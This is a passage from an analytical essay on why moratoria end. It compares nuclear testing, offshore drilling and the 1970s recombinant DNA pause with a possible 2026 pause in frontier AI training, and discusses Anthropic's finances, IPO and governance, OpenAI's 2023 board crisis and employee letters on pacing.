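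Trump's complaint about other countries may have some basis. The United States counts any self-sustaining chain reaction as a test, while Russia and China may think the treaty allows very small ones. Early in 2026 American officials accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The seismic evidence is inconclusive, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, which opposes testing. On-site inspections could settle such disputes, but only once the treaty is in force, and nine countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so.

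Resuming nuclear tests would also help America's rivals. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that Russia and China would resume testing too, and would learn more than the United States because it has more past tests and better computers. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports the same view among other specialists. In the rule C + R > S, R is what rivals gain while a hold lasts, but if Hecker is right, rivals would gain more from the end of the testing moratorium than from its continuation.

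In April 2026 Williams (2026), the head of the NNSA, told a House committee that his agency would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would concentrate on producing weapons. That changes the laboratories' work, and new warheads can also create demand for tests. In August the UN's disarmament chief warned that even considering a return to testing was dangerous (Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova (2026), in *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*).

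The government's actions that autumn were milder. On 30 September, the NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). According to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026), the administration was pressing China by 6 October to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites. Almost a year after the order, the United States had still not exploded a nuclear weapon.

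### Petrol prices and offshore drilling

From 1981, Congress used its yearly spending bills to forbid the Interior Department from selling offshore drilling leases, first off California and later along most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts and in part of the Gulf of Mexico. George H. W. Bush added a presidential order in 1990, which Clinton extended to 2012. The arrangement lasted 27 years, through several changes of party in the White House and Congress.

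The US ban on offshore drilling ended in 2008, after petrol prices rose sharply. In July petrol reached a record average of about $4.11 a gallon, more than a dollar above its price a year earlier. A driver who bought 12 gallons a week was paying about $13 more. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, had dropped his support for the ban in June. President George W. Bush lifted the presidential order on 14 July, and House Republicans stayed in the chamber during the August recess to demand a vote. Barack Obama, the Democratic candidate, said he could accept some drilling as part of a wider deal. On 30 September, five weeks before the election, Congress let the spending clause expire.

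The drilling ban had little to do with the price. In 2007 the government's Energy Information Administration had estimated that opening these waters would not significantly affect production or prices before 2030. But drivers knew what they were paying, and the ban was an easy explanation. Voters could likewise blame a hold on AI for economic trouble it had not caused.

The yearly clause also helped the ban's opponents, who did not need a majority to repeal it because it would expire unless Congress and the president renewed it. Democrats who insisted on renewal would have risked a fight over the whole federal budget just before an election.

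After the moratorium lapsed, the government still had to plan and hold lease sales before companies could drill. Obama, by then president, proposed sales off the Atlantic coast in March 2010. Three weeks later the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. His administration then dropped the plan. The leasing process was slow enough for the spill to change people's minds before drilling began.

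### The DNA pause that ended on schedule

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. This is recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

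- Giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The letter asked for the delay to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them. It also proposed an international meeting early the next year. Researchers therefore knew what would end the pause and roughly when, and they could carry on with most other work.

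About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Some wanted to end the pause without detailed rules. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now also thought the pause should end. The meeting instead matched the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Laboratories would use bacteria that could barely survive outside them, and stronger physical barriers for riskier work. A few experiments remained off limits.

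The two barriers work together. Suppose one bacterium in 1,000 escapes from a laboratory and one in 100 million of those survives outside. If the two chances are independent, one in 100 billion escapes and survives. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, but 1 in 100 million was the standard for an important class of weakened bacteria in the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in June 1976. The NIH, which funds most American medical research, began to loosen the rules a few years later as the feared accidents did not happen.

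It could enforce them because most of the scientists depended on its grants. Berg later observed that his colleagues had mostly worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists now work for companies. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause, and Genentech, an early biotechnology company, was founded in 1976, so investors would also have been at the meeting if it had been held a few years later.

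### What separates the cases

Rivals' actions only partly explain why moratoria ended. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons during the American moratorium, but it held because none of their tests threatened the American lead. Soviet generals had more reason to worry during their own moratorium, since their main rival, the United States, kept testing. Chirac resumed French testing with almost no foreign pressure. This suggests that a small Chinese advance in AI might not end an American pause, but signs that China was about to take the lead could.

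A change of leader matters most when the new leader already opposes the moratorium and can act fast. On 5 September 1995, 12 weeks after Chirac's announcement, France carried out its first test since the moratorium began. When Trump ordered testing, the United States needed much longer to prepare, and the Department of Energy saw no technical reason to test. If the Nevada site had been ready within weeks, the United States might have resumed testing.

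Substitute work seems to win over people whose own work has stopped. It did so at the American weapons laboratories and, to a lesser extent, among biologists who could run other experiments. It did not win over drivers in 2008. Oil companies had plenty of other places to drill, and Democrats pointed out that the industry held 68 million acres of federal leases that were not producing oil or gas, but neither fact lowered gasoline prices.

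A stated condition for restarting helps if the people holding back can meet it by their own efforts. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research could design safer bacteria themselves, whereas Gorbachev needed Reagan to join his pause in nuclear testing. Meeting a condition also doesn't always lead to a restart. The United States did not resume nuclear testing in 1998, even though a clause in its moratorium law freed it to do so.

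Five hand-picked cases cannot show how much each of these factors matters. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives a wider list of technologies that people slowed or gave up despite strong reasons to pursue them, including nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and genetically modified food. AI Impacts later examined a few of them in more depth.

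Grace's list is good evidence against the claim that people always build whatever pays. It doesn't show how often holds succeed, because she collected cases of restraint and did not count the failures. She also acknowledges that some abandoned weapons may not have been very useful. One of her examples reverses the pattern of 2008. American regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, although the infections kill about half a million people a year worldwide. Few voters knew what they were missing, so hardly anyone demanded an end to the ban.

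### How far AI resembles these cases

Nuclear tests brought in no sales revenue, and governments funded the weapons laboratories whether or not they tested, so governments could redirect the money to stockpile stewardship when testing stopped. An AI company that stops training has to fund itself, and its existing models earn less as rivals release better ones. A government could pay the company to do other work, but if the pause lasted long enough to threaten sales, the payments would have to cover far more than salaries.

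Offshore oil is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because companies sell what they extract. But the offshore drilling ban kept companies out of waters where they had no wells, and they went on selling oil from elsewhere. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on future models that left existing ones on sale. Users would be much less likely to notice the loss of a product they had never tried than a rise in petrol prices. That might protect a hold on scaling at first, but if foreign models became plainly better, American customers could see what they were missing.

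In September, OpenAI made resuming conditional on additional safeguards, which is similar to the request for better containment in Berg's letter on the DNA pause. But scientists from many institutions settled the rules for DNA research, and a public funder then enforced them, while OpenAI judged its own safeguards.

Stewardship is the most attractive model but the hardest to copy. American laboratories could learn a lot about existing warheads without producing more powerful ones, because a new design is a separate project that Congress must pay for. AI research has no such separation, since a team that studies why a model makes mistakes may find a way to train a better one, and a model that writes code for safety research can also write code for developing its successor. Work on computer security or on monitoring existing models would carry less of this risk, but the researchers who are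 best at building frontier models may not want to spend years on it.

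## Investors, revenue targets and computing contracts

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. At the end of November investors valued the company at about $1.42 trillion, or 21 times that rate, because they expected it to become far larger, mainly by selling better models. A long hold would put that growth in doubt. Anthropic also has to pay for computing power that it ordered years ahead, while most of its customers can leave at short notice.

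### How capital presses on a hold

A share price depends on profits that investors expect years from now. Suppose they think a company will be worth $2 trillion in four years, and they want a return of 10 per cent a year. They will pay $1,366 billion today, which is $2 trillion divided by 1.1 four times. The table shows how much less they would pay after different kinds of bad news. All the numbers are invented.

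| News | Value today | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,366 billion | None |
| Everything happens six weeks later | $1,351 billion | $15 billion |
| Everything happens a year later | $1,242 billion | $124 billion |
| A rival takes a quarter of the business for good | $1,025 billion | $341 billion |

A six-week delay takes only about 1 per cent off the company's value. Losing customers permanently would hurt investors much more, so they are likely to object more strongly once a hold is long enough for rivals to overtake the company.

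Investors' opinion matters most when the company needs their money. To raise $50 billion, it must sell 500 million new shares at $100 each, or a billion at $50, which would leave the existing owners with a smaller part of the business. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus (the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October and had $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash can disappoint its investors for a while. The pressure is probably greatest in the months before a sale of shares.

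Computing contracts make it harder to wait. *Compute commitments* require an AI company to pay for chips, data centres or cloud capacity over future years. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to use more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over ten years, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029. It may owe some of this money even if it leaves the machines idle. SpaceX and Google, another large supplier, also develop models that compete with Claude, so Anthropic would keep paying two rivals during a hold.

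At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. If it orders too little, it loses customers, and if it orders too much, it may be unable to pay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), he said that the company plans for growth near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, a rate it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. Anthropic should therefore be able to lose a good deal of its expected growth during a hold and still pay for its capacity, though he was speaking before it signed the Amazon contract.

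Anthropic's customers have committed to little future spending in return. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, much of it without a long-term commitment. Contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum spend over several years, but in June its contracted future sales were only $10.8 billion, less than three months' revenue at the time.

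Until now this freedom has mostly helped Anthropic, but customers can also use it to cut their spending quickly. In September 2026, customers who had already been buying a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, according to a measure from the prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

### Directors, founders and trustees

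Directors of an ordinary American company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, but the law does not require them to make the company grow as fast as possible. Courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith, with proper information and without a personal interest in the result. A board that delayed a model because an accident could ruin the company could easily defend that decision. It would have more trouble defending a delay that it expected to leave shareholders permanently worse off for the sake of everyone else.

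Anthropic has reduced that difficulty by becoming a public benefit corporation. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from two days before trading began, the company says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

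The directors may therefore choose a hold that costs shareholders money, but they don't have to. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, so members of the public who thought Anthropic was moving too fast could not sue on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. OpenAI's main company has the same legal status, and it restarted frontier training after six days.

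Control of the board matters more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the board or vote through a sale of the company, even if they oppose a hold. At many other American companies, a fund that owned a few per cent of the shares could campaign to replace directors who had let a rival get ahead.

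The arrangement protects whatever the founders and trustees decide, including a decision to resume. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the trustees could not maintain a pause on scaling if the founders and staff together wanted to end it.

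Anthropic's governance structure also does not cover the company's costs or retain its customers. Shareholders without real control can still sell their shares, which lowers the price at which Anthropic can raise money later.

### From Amodei's essay to Opus 5.5

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and business customers liked it. Amodei published his call for pacing nine days later. On 18 September Reuters, citing three sources, reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter Astra's momentum before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The Straits Times carried the story as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

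Some investors had begun to wonder whether Anthropic would keep its lead in selling AI to businesses. On Ramp, an expense management platform, Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of business spending on AI, compared with 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which lets developers switch easily between companies' models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

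The Ramp figures compare single models, and Anthropic sells several. Anthropic also remained the larger business. Its annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's passed $40 billion in July.

But Anthropic's growth seems to have slowed at that point. An annual rate of $65 billion is about $5.4 billion a month, and Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter averaged only $5.7 billion a month. The comparison is rough, since companies calculate annualised revenue in different ways. Investors who had seen sales multiply sevenfold in seven months would have noticed the slowdown. Even if Anthropic was still well ahead, a shrinking lead could have put it under pressure.

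Not all the financial pressure favoured more scaling. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it was also discussing how to become more profitable, because rising interest rates had made investors keener on early profits. If investors want 12 per cent a year instead of 10, the $1,366 billion company in the table above is worth $1,271 billion, a loss more than six times as large as the one from a six-week delay. Investors who want early profits might welcome a company training fewer expensive models.

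Some of them also thought Astra was no great threat, since large companies are slow to change suppliers. They worried more about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models would pose a particular problem for a hold at the leading American companies, because customers could switch to them without waiting for a rival to release something new.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay and four days after the Reuters story. The company noted in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that this was its first release since it called for pacing, and that outside evaluators, including METR, had tested the model beforehand. It also reported that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on the company's main automated alignment test. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.1 on most work and cost 40 per cent less to run than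 its predecessor, Opus 5. Anthropic called the model its most powerful to date, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Riley's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded the same day with two cheaper versions of GPT-6.

The release didn't break a promise, because Amodei had asked for slower progress rather than a stop, and a model that roughly matches an existing one at a lower cost advances the frontier only a little. Anthropic had almost certainly trained most of the model before the essay appeared. It is unclear whether the company would have released it so soon without Astra. The Reuters story is good evidence that competition and an evaluation of the model's safety were both part of the discussion, but it doesn't show what determined the release date.

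Opus 5.5 also suggests that a company might keep its customers during a hold by competing on price while leaving its best model's capabilities unchanged. But research into running models more cheaply can also make it cheaper to train better ones.

Lower prices would not satisfy every customer. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' talk of slowing down had unsettled some of their startup customers. A startup that builds its product on Claude or GPT-6 may be counting on next year's model to make the product work properly, so a slowdown could hurt it even if every existing model stayed on sale.

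### Two decisions about going public

On the day that Amodei's essay appeared, *Fortune* published an interview in which Sam Altman called an IPO "ill-advised" for the time being because of concern about AI safety. OpenAI put off its listing until 2027 at the earliest, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026).

The postponement of its share sale probably made it easier for OpenAI to pause training two weeks later, since it had no share price or imminent sale to protect. But private investors also want returns, and the company still has to find money for computing. Safety may not have been the only reason for the postponement, since interest rates were rising and OpenAI would have had to compete with a larger rival for investors' money.

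Anthropic went ahead and published its prospectus on 26 October, warning investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In an amendment of 2 November, the company added that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its internal safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger extra safety requirements.

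Anthropic was much less forthcoming about slowing down. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps in Amodei's plan only if the whole industry did. In his view, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and played down what it would give up for safety. His account of the pacing policy became slightly out of date five weeks later, when Anthropic delayed a training run and adopted a 14-day wait on its own.

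Investors who lose money can sue a company that misled them, but their case is weaker if the company warned them of the risk. The warning in Anthropic's prospectus therefore lowers its risk of a lawsuit if it slows down for safety. Anthropic also told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for its computing. A buyer who read both statements would have expected fast growth that safety, among other things, might interrupt.

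None of this discouraged buyers. As of 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next evening it announced that it had sold 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). This raised $81 billion, compared with at most $64 billion under the earlier plan. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

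Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, had predicted in September that calls to slow down would not necessarily bother investors. He said they might worry if the companies meant to cancel their IPOs, stop adding computing power or stop training models, but "that's not what they're saying". Anthropic's contracts support his point. The company signed up for $517 billion of computing in the 11 months to August, according to a figure Randall takes from The Information, and its total commitments rose by another $5.5 billion between one November amendment to the prospectus and the next. Most investors therefore probably did not expect a real hold, so the IPO's success is poor evidence that they would accept one.

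### What six weeks of computing costs

By 10 November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of commitments running to 2045, nearly all for computing. It had to pay $70.7 billion of that in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, EconoTimes reported. Later in November it announced a training delay, and the $70.7 billion can be compared with its revenue over a period as long as that delay.

| Item | Reported figure | Amount for six weeks |
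|---|---|---|
| Payments due | $70.7 billion in 12 months | $8.1 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $17.0 billion in 92 days | $7.7 billion |

If the payments fall evenly over the year, six weeks of them come to $8 billion, slightly more than six weeks of revenue. Anthropic would have owed this money even if it had trained the model on time, and during the delay it could use the same machines to serve customers and do other research. The cost of the delay is therefore only the capacity that nobody can put to other use, plus the sales that the company loses.

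That amount is not public, but a rough estimate is possible. In the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. About 80 per cent therefore went on research. On the same split, research would take $6.5 billion of the $8.1 billion. The remaining steps are guesses:

- Anthropic had set aside a quarter of its research capacity, worth $1.6 billion, for the delayed training run.
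- Staff find other work for three-quarters of that capacity, so the company wastes $0.4 billion.
- The new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent, so a six-week delay loses about $0.8 billion of sales.

On these assumptions the delay costs about $1.2 billion, or a seventh of the computing bill. If customers left and revenue fell by 10 per cent for a year, it would cost another $6.8 billion.

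Anthropic might even save a little money in a hold by letting some of its short-term computing contracts run out, provided it did not need the machines for customers. It spent $5.0 billion on capacity under these contracts in the third quarter, and they cost much more than its long-term ones. This spending and a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

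A hold of several years would strain Anthropic's finances more than a short one. The company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. After the first 12 months, the average cost rises to about $117 billion a year, far above its present revenue.

If a hold kept revenue at the third-quarter rate until then, sales would bring in $288 billion. The cash that Mowshowitz counted and Anthropic's share of the IPO money would add about $223 billion, for a total of $511 billion. Costs other than computing ran at roughly $10 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If they stayed at that rate, Anthropic would spend about $494 billion over the period.

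Anthropic would just about survive, with almost no cash left and another $449 billion of commitments still to come. If customers left and revenue halved, the money would run out in 2029. These calculations exclude the private share sale that accompanied the IPO, as well as tax, pay rises and any new contracts. They suggest that Anthropic's contracts would not force it to end a hold within weeks, and probably not within a year. Shareholders would object long before the cash ran out, because they had bought their shares expecting growth.

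### Why the shares rose on 30 November

Investors do not appear to punish every delay in AI training. Anthropic announced its training delay on the morning of 30 November, and its shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed at $106.45, up 15.86 per cent. The rise added about $190 billion to the company's value, as 정 (2026) reported for a Korean news site in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*.

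There was other news besides the delay. Over the weekend, rumours had spread in the industry that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Reuters then reported that the company had found weaknesses in a form of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Shares in computer-security companies jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9 per cent and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1 per cent. Some investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because the report made its models look more powerful, rather than to reward caution.

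Other AI shares rose too, including Alphabet's, which gained 7.4 per cent. Anthropic's shares had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, so 정 thinks bargain hunters were also buying. More than half of the day's gain came after the market opened, when investors already knew about the delay.

Economists measure the effect of a single announcement by estimating how far the shares would have moved without it. If Anthropic's shares usually move one and a half times as far as the Nasdaq index, the Nasdaq's rise of 1.45 per cent that day implies an expected gain of about 2.2 per cent, and 13.7 per cent is left to explain. But the figure of one and a half is a guess, because the shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, which is too short a time to establish how they normally move. Even a perfect estimate could not separate the effect of the delay from that of the encryption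 story.

The rise counts against the idea that markets will not tolerate any delay. It fits the first table, in which a six-week delay cost about 1 per cent of a company's value, an amount that other news could easily hide. Anthropic also waited to announce the delay until ten days after the IPO had closed and the money had arrived. A company that still needed buyers for its shares might have been less willing to announce one.

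Investors reacted differently in September. AI shares fell around the world on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, and Randall attributes the fall to fear of an industry-wide slowdown. Both reactions make sense if investors distinguish between a short delay at Anthropic, which hardly affects chipmakers' sales, and a slowdown at every developer, which would reduce them. An industry-wide slowdown might even help Anthropic, because its rivals could not overtake it in the meantime.

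### What a hold could do to the economy

A government could oppose a hold on scaling even if it did not care who led in AI. Anthropic alone has promised to pay Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft at least $389.9 billion. These companies in turn buy chips, buildings and electricity, so much of the spending goes to people who have nothing to do with training models.

A country's economic growth depends on how fast spending rises, so a hold could reduce growth even if no data centres closed. Suppose that in an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, companies raise their yearly investment in AI from $500 billion to $700 billion. If half of the extra $200 billion goes on imported equipment, the other half adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth. If investment then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to growth the following year. The investment figures are invented, but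 a finance minister in any country with an AI boom would face the same arithmetic.

A fall in share prices could do more damage, because households spend less when their savings lose value. If shares lost $5 trillion and households cut spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $150 billion, or half a per cent of the economy. The government would also collect less capital gains tax.

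AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026 even though no lasting hold on scaling was in place. The S&P 500 lost 3.1 per cent in November and the Nasdaq 3.8 per cent, their largest November falls since the 2008 financial crisis. 정 cites doubts about whether AI investment would pay, uncertainty over the management of the chipmaker Nvidia, and the prospect of higher interest rates. Ministers might fear that a hold would turn a bad month into a crash, or they might decide that companies had ordered too much computing too quickly and that a slower build-up would be less risky.

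If developers only postpone a release or a pretraining run, their contracts stay in force and customers keep using the data centres. Parrack's proposal to cap the computing power used for research while companies go on deploying AI would have a similar effect, at least until companies needed to place new orders. A training ban lasting years would hurt builders, chipmakers and lenders much more, because developers would have less reason to order more capacity.

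American officials have not used this argument much in the remarks that drew attention. When Mike Johnson and Scott Bessent spoke about slowing down in September, both stressed the race with China. They may also have been thinking of the economy, since politicians can defend a policy more comfortably by citing national security than share prices. Suppliers have less reason to be discreet. Anthropic has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, so Google can calculate fairly precisely how much it would lose if the contract were cancelled, and it would probably tell Washington early.

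## Employees: pressure to resume and pressure to slow down

A supplier such as Google would have to lobby against a hold from outside, but an AI company's own researchers can pressure it more directly by leaving. Their departures can make a hold harder to maintain if they want to get back to work, or a restart harder to carry out if they think it is reckless.

### Why a company cannot easily replace them

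Few people have trained a frontier model, and much of what they know is not written down. A company that lost most of its staff with this experience would still have its data centres but might need many months to rebuild the team. Competition for these people began early. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever turned down $6 million a year from Google when he joined OpenAI soon after its start in 2015.

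Unhappy researchers can join a rival or start one. Seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another competitor. A researcher who leaves during a hold can add to both C and R in the rule C + R > S, because the company loses a skilled person and a competitor gains one.

Staff also receive much of their pay in shares, usually over several years. This discourages them from leaving, because they would give up the shares still to come, and gives them a personal interest in the company's value. In court in May 2026, Sutskever put his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, and Greg Brockman had already acknowledged owning around $30 billion. If a hold cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, Brockman would lose about $3 billion on paper. Most researchers own far less, but their shares may still be worth more than everything else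 they have.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors ran a non-profit that controlled the company, so investors could not vote them out. They also removed Brockman as chairman. He resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, then the director of research, and two other researchers.

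Altman's supporters spent the weekend negotiating for his return, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatures at first. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Sutskever, a director who had helped to remove Altman.

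Investors were looking into legal action, and worried customers were contacting Anthropic. Rivals were trying to hire OpenAI's researchers, and the head of the software company Salesforce offered to match their salaries. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a large purchase of existing shares, including employees', at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that deal was now at risk.

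On Monday the board was still prepared to find out whether staff would really leave. By late Tuesday it had agreed to bring Altman back. He returned on Wednesday 22 November, and the share sale went ahead. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, and Altman accepted an internal investigation, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct did not require his removal.

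The staff showed that they could defeat a board, but they can't have been demanding a return to scaling, because scaling had never stopped. The board had not halted any training, and Shear said he wanted to go on selling OpenAI's products. Anonymous sources told reporters that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how quickly to commercialise AI. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later testified that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

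### Money, loyalty and a badly explained decision

The share sale gave employees a strong reason to sign. In an invented example, an employee hopes to sell $2 million of shares and thinks the sale has a 90 per cent chance of going ahead if Altman returns, but only 30 per cent if he does not. Altman's return would then raise the employee's expected proceeds by $1.2 million. A job at Microsoft would not have replaced that money. An employee in this position could have signed without any opinion of Altman or of AI safety.

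Loyalty explains the first resignations better than financial interest does. Brockman, Pachocki and the two other researchers resigned on the Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and they put their own shares at risk by leaving.

The board also explained itself badly. Sutskever had spent about a year collecting evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*, but most employees saw none of it that weekend, so those who might have sided with the directors had little reason to. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* quotes the employees' letter, which objected first to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Toner has since said that many employees also feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

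The number of signatures exaggerates how strongly people felt, because each signature made the next one easier. Take 100 employees, again with invented numbers:

- 20 will sign whatever the others do.
- 30 will sign once 20 people have.
- 40 will sign once 50 people have.
- 7 will sign once 90 people have.

In the end 97 sign, although only 20 cared enough to sign first. At OpenAI, anyone who refused to sign risked being left at an empty company with worthless shares, while those who signed could fall back on Microsoft's offer. Even Sutskever testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

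Poor communication was probably the main reason a revolt by Altman's allies became nearly unanimous, and the money at stake made it urgent. A board that imposed a hold after an alarming test, published the result and protected employees' chance to sell shares might keep much more of its staff. It would still risk losing them if the chief executive opposed the hold and a rich competitor offered everybody a job.

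### What employees asked for in July 2026

In their next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, AI employees wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said industry and governments might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and strengthen oversight, but every company and country was under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow the whole field.

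The employees asked only that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down at the time, although ABC7 Los Angeles' headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), suggested they had.

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, and its website later listed 1,171. By September the total was above 1,300, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). The signatories included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Thinking Machines (虎嗅网's *硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度* (2026)).

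| | Letter to OpenAI's board, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 747 of 770 employees | 1,171 people at several companies |
| Recipient | The board | The US government |
| Demand | New directors and Altman's return | Support for tools to pace AI research |
| Threat | To leave for Microsoft | None |
| Employers' position | Board opposed | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour |
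| Outcome | Altman's return two days later | No direct effect on training |

Dario Amodei signed the 2026 letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both officially endorsed it. Employees of those two companies therefore risked very little by signing. The signatories were also a small minority of the companies' staff. Even if all 1,171 had worked at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, they would have been only 26 per cent of its staff, and they came from several companies, some far larger.

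The signatories' personal comments suggest that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow what he described as a "deadly race". Schulman hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. 虎嗅网 points out that regulation could protect the biggest companies by making it harder for others to enter the market, which would benefit many signatories as shareholders. This financial interest doesn't mean their fears were insincere.

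### The week before Amodei's essay

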